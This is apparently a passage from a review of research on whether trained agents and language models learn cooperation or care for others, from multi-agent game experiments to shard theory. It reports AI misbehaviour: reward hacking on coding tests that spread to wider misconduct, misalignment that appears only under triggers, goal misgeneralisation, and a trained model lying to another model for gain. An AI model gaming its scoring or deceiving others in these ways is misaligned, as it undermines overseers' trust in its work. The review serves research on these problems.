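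These scores measure how much agents earn, not how much they cooperate. An agent may score badly because it keeps helping players that give nothing back. The strangers' own earnings are better evidence of helpfulness, and on average they were higher alongside agents trained on a shared reward. So some helpfulness carries over to new partners, although the agents had no chance to unlearn it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Selfish agents again scored higher on average, while agents with a shared reward did better in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and some versions of Commons Harvest. In Coins, a relative of the Coin Game used to test LOLA, the researchers watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. Every method's score looked good only because the scale started from a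 random agent that did terribly.

High scores were also misleading in a 2023 competition based on these games, which *Melting Pot Contest* describes as a test of cooperation with new partners. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed entries from the 23 teams, using labels for the social abilities that each of 51 scenarios required. They estimated how likely each entry was to have each ability, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them. The top entries did better than the others mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winner was a handwritten program tailored to the games. The estimates are rough because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios.

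*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest that measures how well language-model agents find opportunities for mutual gain, which a purely selfish agent could also do.

### Keeping the skill but pursuing something else

An agent can also learn a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

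The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what earned it reward.

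In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean the first agent was better at staying alive. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

An agent rewarded for helping might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied helping in training, such as staying close to its partner. It would look helpful until it faced a situation where staying close didn't help.

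But an agent rewarded only for its own gains might come to pursue helping for its own sake if helping had regularly led to those gains. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this more plausible. Their agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, as if keys were a goal in themselves.

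Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. The generosity people carry over from lasting relationships to strangers could have a similar origin.

However, a misgeneralised goal can be easy to train away. CoinRun agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. By analogy, an agent that sometimes meets partners who never repay it may learn to help only those who do. Varied training would then make both misdirected help and generosity less likely to arise by accident.

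### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers can also try to calculate an agent's reward from its behaviour, rather than test one motive at a time. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. However, different rewards can produce identical behaviour. A player that always pays in the pay-1-give-3 game might care about its partner, with w above 1/3, or it might enjoy paying by an amount worth more than 1. More observations of the same pair won't distinguish these explanations. Introducing a new partner that gains nothing from the payment would, because only a player that enjoys paying would continue.

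Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed this idea mathematically. They assume that each agent's total reward is

own reward + λ · average reward of the others

where λ is the agent's altruism. It is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for one that likes to harm others. They proved that observing a single group isn't generally enough to recover the agents' own rewards, even for an observer who already knows every λ. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can work out the rewards up to a constant, and not knowing λ adds no further ambiguity. One extra agent can provide enough variety. With three agents that play in pairs, for example, there are three different pairs to observe.

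Villin and Dimitrakakis found that when an estimate does not separate an agent's altruism from its own preferences, using that estimate to design a more altruistic agent can produce a hostile one.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that agents know one another's rewards, play close to an equilibrium, and are each equally altruistic towards everyone. Many people don't meet the last condition because they care more about friends than about strangers. An agent that is still learning may not play close to an equilibrium.

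### Whether reward becomes the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse the reward used to train an agent with the agent's goal. He described reward as something that changes the agent, and left open what the changed agent will pursue.

In Cross's learning rule, for example, reward changes the agent's probability of cooperating, but the agent stores only that probability, so nothing in its policy refers to reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained with a reward for eating pizza would prefer the reward to the pizza.

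An experiment in CoinRun gives some support to this distinction. The agent had one network component that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent's actions therefore followed neither the true reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

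One objection is that the learning algorithm still reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. If training continues, a disposition that loses reward should fade, whatever the agent pursued at first. Turner's distinction then matters mainly after training ends, or in situations that training rarely covers.

Another objection is that the argument applies to only some learners. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited it to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment. A Q-learner, by contrast, picks whichever action has the highest estimated reward. Critics also say that humans and current language models may well pursue reward, and they point to models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. A capable agent could also learn how its reward is produced and start to seek it.

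The evidence supports a modest version of Turner's claim, that an agent need not adopt its reward as a goal. It doesn't show that agents never will, or that they will become kind. The second conclusion depends on wider claims about how values form, including those of shard theory, which Turner helped to develop.

### The same tests for people

People also give less when nobody is watching or when giving costs more. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment contributed far less when nobody could punish them. If an agent's cooperation fell that much without the threat of punishment, researchers would call it a strategy. Yet most of the students paid to punish people they would never meet again, and many people give money away in the dictator game.

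Almost everyone with values also responds to incentives, so responding to them doesn't rule out having a value. A better measure is how much a person or agent keeps helping once helping is no longer rewarded, and how much they will give up to continue. For both people and agents, this should be measured in the game's own score, and a comparison needs a morally neutral task alongside the helpful one.

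Learning makes the comparison harder because, as the online essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out, an agent whose training has ended only acts, while people act and learn at the same time. Letting the agent keep learning doesn't solve this by itself. A Cross learner with very small steps gives up cooperating so slowly that it would look committed to cooperation in a 20-round experiment. Researchers could compare how people and agents first respond to a change that both can detect, or compare them after both have settled into stable behaviour. For the first comparison, the agent must have trained under varied conditions, as Mao and colleagues' agents did, or it may not have learned what the change means.

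People come to a one-off game after a lifetime of repeated dealings with others, while many agents have only ever played one game with the same few partners. A fair test would also give agents a comparably varied history, then introduce strangers who can't repay them.

Researchers also need to know where an agent's motive came from. Mao and colleagues' most helpful agent crossed wide deserts because its designers had penalised it for being ahead. An agent trained only on the fruit it ate would be a better test of whether ordinary reward can produce a value. To show that it valued helping, it would have to keep crossing the desert after the short agent stopped doing anything useful in return, while it was still learning and could tell that helping no longer got it more fruit.

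## Fair offers in the ultimatum game, from 2024

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two Q-learners can learn to divide money equally in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The agents were rewarded only with the money they received, and neither copied anyone. Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside influences such as reputation or imitation.

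In each round, two agents divide a sum of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder picks one of the same amounts as its minimum acceptable offer. The agents swap roles after every round, so each has two tables of estimates, one for proposing and one for responding. Both agents remember the last round's offer and minimum, which gives nine possible situations, with three choices in each, so each table holds 27 estimates. The estimates start as random numbers between 0 and 1.

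### Where equal splits appear

The outcome depends on the learning rate α and the discount factor γ:

| α | γ | What the agents settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly equal splits, otherwise offers of 0.3 that the responder accepts |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers of 0.3 that the responder accepts |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | An unstable mixture, because new experience quickly overwrites old |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything and proposers offer almost at random |

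With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, offers and minimums of 0.8 almost disappear. Nearly all offers and minimums are 0.5 when the low option is 0.1, but that share falls to about 80 percent when the low option is 0.25 and to about half when it is 0.45.

Zheng and colleagues also report that their trained responders would reject offers below 20 percent of the total about 80 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. But they take the 80 percent figure from the minimum offers that responders set. Few of these rejections actually happen, because by then almost every offer meets the responder's minimum.

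### How refusal raises the offer

For roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the agents mainly learn to avoid failed deals. Responders drop the 0.8 minimum first, since only the highest offer meets it. Proposers then stop offering 0.8, which is always accepted but leaves them with only 0.2. Offers of 0.3 to a responder with a minimum of 0.5 earn neither agent anything, so that combination dies out too. The remaining pairs are a responder that accepts 0.3 with a proposer that offers either 0.3 or 0.5, and a pair whose offer and minimum are both 0.5.

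In the second phase, a proposer that offers 0.5 to an undemanding responder discovers that it can offer 0.3 and keep 0.7. The responder may then raise its minimum to 0.5 and reject every lower offer. Either the proposer returns to offering 0.5 and the pair stays at an equal split, or the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Equal splits can also break down early. A responder that lowers its minimum loses nothing at first, but the proposer may then learn to offer less.

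Exploration rarely changes a pair's preferences once they are strong, so the 80 percent above is mostly a share of pairs. Identical pairs of learners can end up dividing the money 50–50 or 75–25, depending on what happened early in training.

To see why refusing can pay, suppose one agent always proposes, an arrangement that gave similar results. Accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 3 to the responder when γ is 0.9. If it refuses for a few rounds and then gets 0.5 in every round, its discounted total is:

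| Rounds of refusal | Responder's total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 2.95 |

The responder loses 0.9 by refusing three offers, then gains 0.2 per round of equal splits, so it recovers the loss after five rounds. Refusing up to four times is worthwhile even after discounting.

The proposer also has a reason to hold out. It earns 5 by giving in immediately, but a total of 5.10 if the responder gives up after three refusals. Each side can gain by outlasting the other for a few rounds, which may be why some pairs end up at 0.3. The agents' estimates come to reflect these payoffs through experience, not calculation.

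If one refusal is enough to bring fair offers, the responder gains by refusing when γ is more than twice the low offer. That threshold is 0.9 for a low offer of 0.45 and 0.6 for a low offer of 0.3. Zheng and colleagues found that pairs were divided about evenly between fair and low offers at both thresholds. The learning rate also matters, so two matching cases don't prove the rule, but they fit the view that equal splits here result from bargaining.

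### What the result depends on

These proposers observe the responder's previous minimum. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested a version in which the proposer remembers only its own last offer. When both agents pursued only money, fair offers disappeared and the agents settled on 0.3. This proposer has less information than in the usual game, where it at least learns whether its offer failed. Still, refusal evidently does little to raise offers when the proposer can't remember it.

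The short menu also matters, because the only option between a stingy offer and an overgenerous one is exactly half. The payoffs don't specifically favour an equal split. If the middle option were 0.6, the responder would have even more reason to hold out for it, and the proposer would still do better with 0.4 than with nothing. Random starting behaviour also favours the middle option. Against minimums picked at random from the menu, offering 0.5 earns the proposer 0.33 on average, compared with 0.23 for 0.3 and 0.20 for 0.8. When Zheng and colleagues changed the options to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, equal splits still prevailed over a narrower range of α and γ, but half was again the middle option. They acknowledge the coarse menu as a limitation.

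The agents also meet the same partner in every round. People refuse low offers even in a single encounter, when refusing can't lead to a better offer later.

The Q-learning result could help explain human fairness if people carry a habit of refusing low offers from repeated dealings into one-off games, much as Peysakhovich and Rand found with generosity. But the simulated agents never played a one-off game after learning to bargain, so it isn't clear that they would keep refusing low offers in one.

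### Finer menus and single encounters

Older models give some idea of what happens without a short menu and a regular partner. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, divided a sum into 40 units and matched proposers and responders at random from two large populations. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation. A small fraction of each population, the "noise", chose at random because they had mistaken the game for another. The most common offer depended on which population had more noise:

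| Noise among responders, compared with proposers | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 times as high | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| A tenth as high | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth as high or less | 1 |

Even the highest of these offers is only a little over 20 percent. It stays above the minimum because responders who would refuse very low offers rarely receive them, and so lose almost nothing by being willing to refuse. These responders therefore disappear slowly, and while enough of them remain, proposers can't profit by offering less.

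Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied learners that become more likely to repeat a choice the more money it earns. Their offers didn't fall quickly towards the minimum, and where the learners ended up depended on how they started. Roth and Erev compared them with people in four countries who played ten games, each against a new opponent. In the first game, the most common proposal in every country was an equal split. It was still an equal split in the United States and Slovenia by the tenth game, but proposers in Israel most often asked to keep 60 percent, and those in Japan 55 or 60 percent. Learners that started with each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way. Reinforcement can therefore explain how people's offers change with practice, but not why they began with an equal split.

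The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a Q-learning model by Wu and co-authors that has no fixed menu. Agents on a grid learn to raise, lower or keep their current offer and the minimum they will accept. They reached fairer outcomes than agents that copied successful neighbours, which suggests that fairness doesn't depend entirely on a three-option menu. However, agents on a grid keep dealing with the same neighbours, so the model doesn't test single encounters.

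### Fairness through copying

Imitating successful agents can also lead to nearly equal offers. Chen, Belmonte and Griffin (2020), in *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness*, simulated 150 agents that met at random, paid a cost of living each round and moved towards the behaviour of richer agents. When the cost was 10 percent of the sum being split, offers usually ended up between 42 and 54 percent, and the lowest offers agents would accept between 15 and 31 percent. When the cost was 40 percent, offers fell to between 28 and 41 percent.

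The starting conditions explain much of this. If minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an offer of p succeeds with probability p and earns the proposer p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is one half. Agents that offer about half therefore do well early on, and the others become more like them through copying.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, found a related problem in the model by Gale and colleagues. New strategies in that model are drawn from the whole range of possible offers, so their offers average about half the total and keep raising the overall average. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let new strategies differ only slightly from existing ones, new strategies had to appear much more often to produce the same average offer.

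They also compared such models with the minimums people set in experiments. If refusing never brings a benefit and persists only through noise, the most common minimum should be close to zero, and higher minimums should be increasingly rare. The experiments don't show this pattern. The published version, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), leaves open explanations based on commitment, in which people known to refuse low offers receive better ones.

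Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners benefit from refusing in a similar way, because the proposer can respond to the minimum they set. People also use this kind of pressure to some extent. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), participants could commit themselves before a multi-stage ultimatum game, and responders took advantage of this, though less than theory predicts.

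### Learning to return an investment

In the trust game, withholding money can have the same effect as refusing an offer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, again gave each agent a table for each role. In their version, the investor keeps or hands over a single unit, and the trustee returns half of the tripled amount or nothing. Human investors send about half their money on average, and human trustees return about 37 percent of what they receive.

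At first, the simulated trustees learned to keep everything, so investors stopped investing. Trustees then gained nothing by keeping everything, and they began choosing to return half. Investors then learned to invest after a return and hold back after a betrayal. With a small α and a large γ, investing and returning became the most common combination, but more random moves made it less common.

Zheng and colleagues varied the share that a trustee returns. They found that investors needed to get back at least what they had put in, which is a third of the tripled amount. Trust failed if the trustee had to return more than about 80 percent, and was highest if the trustee could keep at least half. They take this as a sign that trustworthiness depends on a desire for fair division.

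Deterrence could explain the threshold at one half just as well, without a preference for fairness, which the trustee's reward doesn't include. Suppose the trustee normally returns a share s of the tripled amount, and loses one round of investment if it betrays the investor. By betraying, it gains s of the tripled amount now and loses 1 − s of it in the next round. With a discount factor of γ, the trustee has nothing to gain overall from betrayal as long as s is at most γ/(1 + γ), which is 47 percent when γ is 0.9.

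People also trust more when they have future interactions to protect. In experiments cited in the review by Zheng and colleagues, experienced players trusted much less in repeated games of a known length than in games with no fixed end. But learning can also reduce trust, as it did in some settings with high returns in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026), which uses larger groups and fixed roles. Feedback from past outcomes to future payoffs made the decline worse.

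### Fairness as a second objective

Zhang and colleagues also built agents that care about fairness directly. Each agent has one table for money and another for fairness, which earns a reward of r whenever both players receive the same amount. It chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − ω) · money estimate + ω · fairness estimate

where ω is the weight on fairness. As with inequity aversion, the designers supply the motive. With ω at 0, the agents choose 0.5 about 85 percent of the time. With r at 0.2, raising ω changes their behaviour as follows:

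| ω | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly offers 0.5 | Mostly sets a minimum of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Offers 0.5 | More often sets a minimum of 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Offers 0.5 | More often sets a minimum of 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues call responders in the middle row "forgiving" because they accept an occasional low offer from a proposer that is normally fair. The rewards for a single round explain the reversal. Accepting 0.3 earns the responder 0.3(1 − ω). Refusing earns it 0.2ω, because the reward for equality also applies when both players get nothing. So refusing is better only if ω is above 0.6. At low ω, the responder still needs a high minimum acceptable offer to stop the proposer from offering less.

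Zhang and colleagues then gave the fairness objective only to the responder, and let the proposer remember only its own last offer. As r and ω increased, offers rose from 0.3 to equal splits. If the responder's weight on fairness is high enough, it earns more reward by refusing a low offer than by accepting it, even in a single round. People also refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again, but this responder would have a reason to do so only because its designers rewarded equality.

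## Reinforcement learning on models trained on human text, from 2024

A language model may refuse a low offer in its first game because its training text describes people who did, whereas an agent that starts from random settings learns to refuse low offers only if refusing has increased its reward.

Language models learn to predict human writing before they receive any reward, so human evolution and culture have already shaped them. Developers then usually train them in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Preference training or reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly.

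If a model trained on human text cooperates, we can't conclude that reward alone produces cooperation, because the model may be reproducing patterns from that text. But we can see how reward changes an existing disposition. Comparisons with agents trained from scratch are also rough because language models are much larger, receive their games as written instructions and may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from textbooks. Training may change the model less than it seems to. In their 2023 review, Tennant and colleagues cite a suggestion that fine-tuning merely puts a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unaltered model.

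### Sharing a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fish population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each. Two other scenarios, about grazing and pollution, use the same arithmetic. Across all three, the 2024 results were:

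| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 percent | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47 percent | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 percent | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20 percent | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7 percent | 32 |
| Eight others | 0 | 20 to 24 |

Most of the failures look more like poor planning than greed, since even a selfish agent would do better if the lake survived. Piatti and colleagues also attribute them to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Agents lasted much longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The prompt in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) states the sustainable amount, so it gives agents the result of a calculation as well as a moral idea.

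Conversation reduced overuse by 21 percent. In one run, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it. On average, though, such newcomers did damage, lowering the survival rate for GPT-4o from 53 to 33 percent. Perolat and colleagues' agents, which had no language, had preserved their apples only by shooting competitors out of the game.

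We can't tell from GovSim what reinforcement learning contributes, because Piatti and colleagues did no training of their own and the models they tested differ in size, data and earlier training.

### Reasoning models in public goods games

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, are trained with extra reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent has 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. Agents also choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions.

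| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 percent |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 percent |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 percent |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 percent |

People in the experiment that this one copies contributed 18.3 tokens. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Llama's written explanations were about maximising the project's earnings, and o1-mini's were about maximising its own payoff by contributing nothing.

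*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (February 2025) reported that o1 cooperated and punished less than GPT-4o. In mixed groups of four, o1 also reduced the others' cooperation.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on cooperation, because they compare different products, which may also differ in size and data. More reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, although the figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

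### The same model before and after training

A better comparison follows one model through its training, which holds its size constant. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, did this in October 2026 with seven families of open models, each with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. These are the average cooperation rates, in percent:

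| Cooperative choice | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training or RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a public good | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Take less of a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Pay so that two others gain | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer for a job that needs one person | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Most of the fall happens during instruction tuning, before any reinforcement learning. This fits Binz and colleagues' finding that further training makes models less like the people in behavioural experiments.

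However, the high rates in the first column may not reflect a disposition to cooperate. Three of the seven text-prediction models contributed to the public good at least 98 percent of the time, whether a contributor got back 80 or 40 percent of each unit. They may have favoured one of the options. Agents that ignore their own losses can look generous, as Mao and colleagues' orchard agents did. Other text-prediction models seldom contributed, and in the Nemotron family instruction tuning raised contributions from about 16 to 53 percent.

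The last stage of training also had mixed effects, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always push cooperation in the same direction. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from about 36 to 4 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, perhaps because the model had become better at working out that it would earn more by keeping its money. In the Zephyr family, preference training raised contributions from 54 to 89 percent. In the Nemotron family, reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered them from 53 to 41 percent, but later reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation across the games.

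Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds a model was shown. Extending the record from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in text-prediction models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 after the last stage of training. The difference between 8 and 11 could be due to chance. Cooperation may have fallen because a model with a longer record responds to old defections, its partner responds in turn, and neither starts cooperating again.

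In another test, the researchers told models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 percent chance of another. In the public goods game, a purely strategic player would stop contributing in the last round, but models contributed about 74 percent of the time when told it was the last and 73 percent when told another was likely. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of another round made models more restrained, by 6 percentage points before further training, 14 after instruction tuning and 25 after the final training stage. Later training seems to make restraint more strategic in that game, though the size of the effect varied a lot between model families.

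*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (May 2025) tested models in games where the highest payoff required an unethical act, such as breaking a contract. More capable models did not generally behave more ethically, and the models' choices depended strongly on the type of game.

### Training on selfish rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025). They had instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each play against themselves, with each player trained on its own reward. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the choices renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it. All the models at first earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but their earnings gradually fell to that level.

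In another game, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages before making their demands. They average 50 per round if all the coins go to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both demand everything.

The trained models told each other their hands honestly, then demanded all the coins. Lying would have gained them little, since the other player was going to demand everything anyway. But when the researchers trained a Qwen model against a fixed, more accommodating model, GPT-OSS-120B, the Qwen model sometimes lied about which hand won and persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to ask for less.

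The result closely resembles that of independent learners that started from scratch. Training on human text made these models more cooperative at first, but it did not keep them cooperating. Training against earlier versions of themselves did not help on its own, although training against a mix of fixed strategies was enough to produce cooperation in Weis and colleagues' small sequence models.

Changing what the models learned from helped. Models rewarded for both players' gains averaged 49.9 with each other in the coin game, but only 17.5 against selfish models, which got 50.6. Piche and colleagues also used Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA that accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner's. In most runs, the resulting models cooperated with cooperators and withheld cooperation from defectors. A selfish learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate, because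 exploiting it brought no advantage. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy models.

### Training on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (October 2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared rewards for the model's own payoff with two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological, or duty-based, reward penalises defecting against a player who has just cooperated.

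In the pay-1-give-3 game, cooperating always adds 2 to the players' total, so the utilitarian reward favours cooperating with everyone. The deontological reward does not penalise defecting against a defector.

A model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when the researchers switched to a moral reward. Some of what the models learned also carried over to four other two-player games. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where this lowered the joint payoff. It had apparently learned to pick the cooperative option rather than to increase the joint payoff, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right rather than to get the coin.

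*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to show much generalisation. Supervised fine-tuning can also produce such changes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used it to shift GPT-4o's choices, training on a small set of decisions calculated from either a selfish or a moral utility function.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 percent after it was trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language. They fell only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player games, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability.

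Training an agent from scratch on numbers would give it no basis for connecting contributions to a pot with avoiding harm in a different setting. The language model probably learned that connection from human text, and rewarding one kind of conduct strengthened the other.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. The models misbehaved much less in these other ways when their instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, although they still cheated. The April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also concludes that the effects of reward hacking generalise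 widely.

Associations learned from human text plausibly explain this. In human writing, people who secretly cheat at work are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen other dishonest behavior too. Exploiting a flaw with permission is not dishonest, so the same action then has different associations. If the reward for cheating were the only cause, changing the instructions should have made little difference.

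Changing the framing may not fully solve the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide wider misconduct, which then appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might behave well in ordinary tests and badly in situations that resemble its training, so researchers need to test it in both.

### Wearing away or selecting

One reading of these results is that reinforcement learning gradually removes the dispositions a model learned from human data and leaves whatever earns reward. Steven Byrnes argues that future systems will lose what they learned from human data in this way. The fall in DeepSeekMath's contributions fits this reading, because its reward was unrelated to sharing.

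On the other reading, reinforcement learning selects among dispositions the model learned from human text. That text describes both generous people and cheats, and a model that has learned to predict both can come to act like either. This better explains why cheating on code spreads to other misconduct and why moral training on numerical games reduces harm elsewhere. If reinforcement learning only wore these dispositions away, it might remove good conduct, but that wouldn't by itself produce connected changes in behaviour that nobody rewarded. The drift to defection in Piche and colleagues' experiment fits either reading.

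To tell them apart, researchers could start with a model that cooperates in the pay-1-give-3 game and responds sensibly to changes in the payoffs. They would train one copy on its own payoff until it defects, and train another for just as long on something unrelated to other players, such as correct arithmetic. They would then reward both copies for cooperating and count how many games each needs to recover. As a baseline, they could use a network of the same size that had learned only from simulated games. Throughout, they would also test honesty and helpfulness in written tasks that never earn reward.

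If reinforcement learning wears dispositions away, the arithmetic copy should also become less cooperative, and the selfish copy should relearn cooperation about as slowly as the baseline, without regaining its honesty and helpfulness. If reinforcement learning selects among them, the arithmetic copy should change little, while the selfish copy should quickly recover its cooperation and become more honest and helpful as it does. Both could be true at different stages, so the researchers would need to repeat the test after increasingly long periods of selfish training.

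## The dispute over whether trained agents would come to care about others

Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued about whether a trained agent would come to care about people. Most of the debate has taken place in online essays and their comments. Researchers rely more on comparisons with human brains and evolution than on experiments with artificial agents, although the experiments are relevant to several of their claims.

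### Copying the learner without repeating its evolution

Humans are evidence that a learner can come to care about others. They adopt children who aren't related to them and pay for malaria nets in countries they will never visit. A common reply is that natural selection favoured kindness in humans because our ancestors lived among relatives and dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours, and that these reasons don't apply to AI.

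In an online discussion in 2022, the AI researcher Quintin Pope answered that these reasons needn't concern an engineer. He argued that evolution produced a way of learning, and that each person's values grow out of that learning and their own experience. Researchers can study this process directly, since it already exists and usually makes people fairly kind. Pope compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned to fly by studying birds and didn't have to repeat their evolution.

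Supporters of this view also suggested that human learning is already close to what we would want in an AI. Even if only one person in a billion would treat weaker creatures well if given great power, picking out that person would take only about 30 yes-or-no choices, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. But those choices are among people who already have human brains and upbringings, so their number doesn't measure how far a randomly initialised network is from having either.

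Other participants objected that people are much kinder to one another than to animals, and that a powerful AI might treat us as we treat animals. The hopeful view also depends on the untested claim that whatever makes humans kind would also make a machine kind, even without a human body or childhood.

### Shard theory

Later in 2022, Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how this learning works. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person has a "shard", an influence on their decisions that becomes active when friendship is relevant. They now value the friendship itself, which fits Turner's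 view that reward changes a learner without necessarily becoming its goal.

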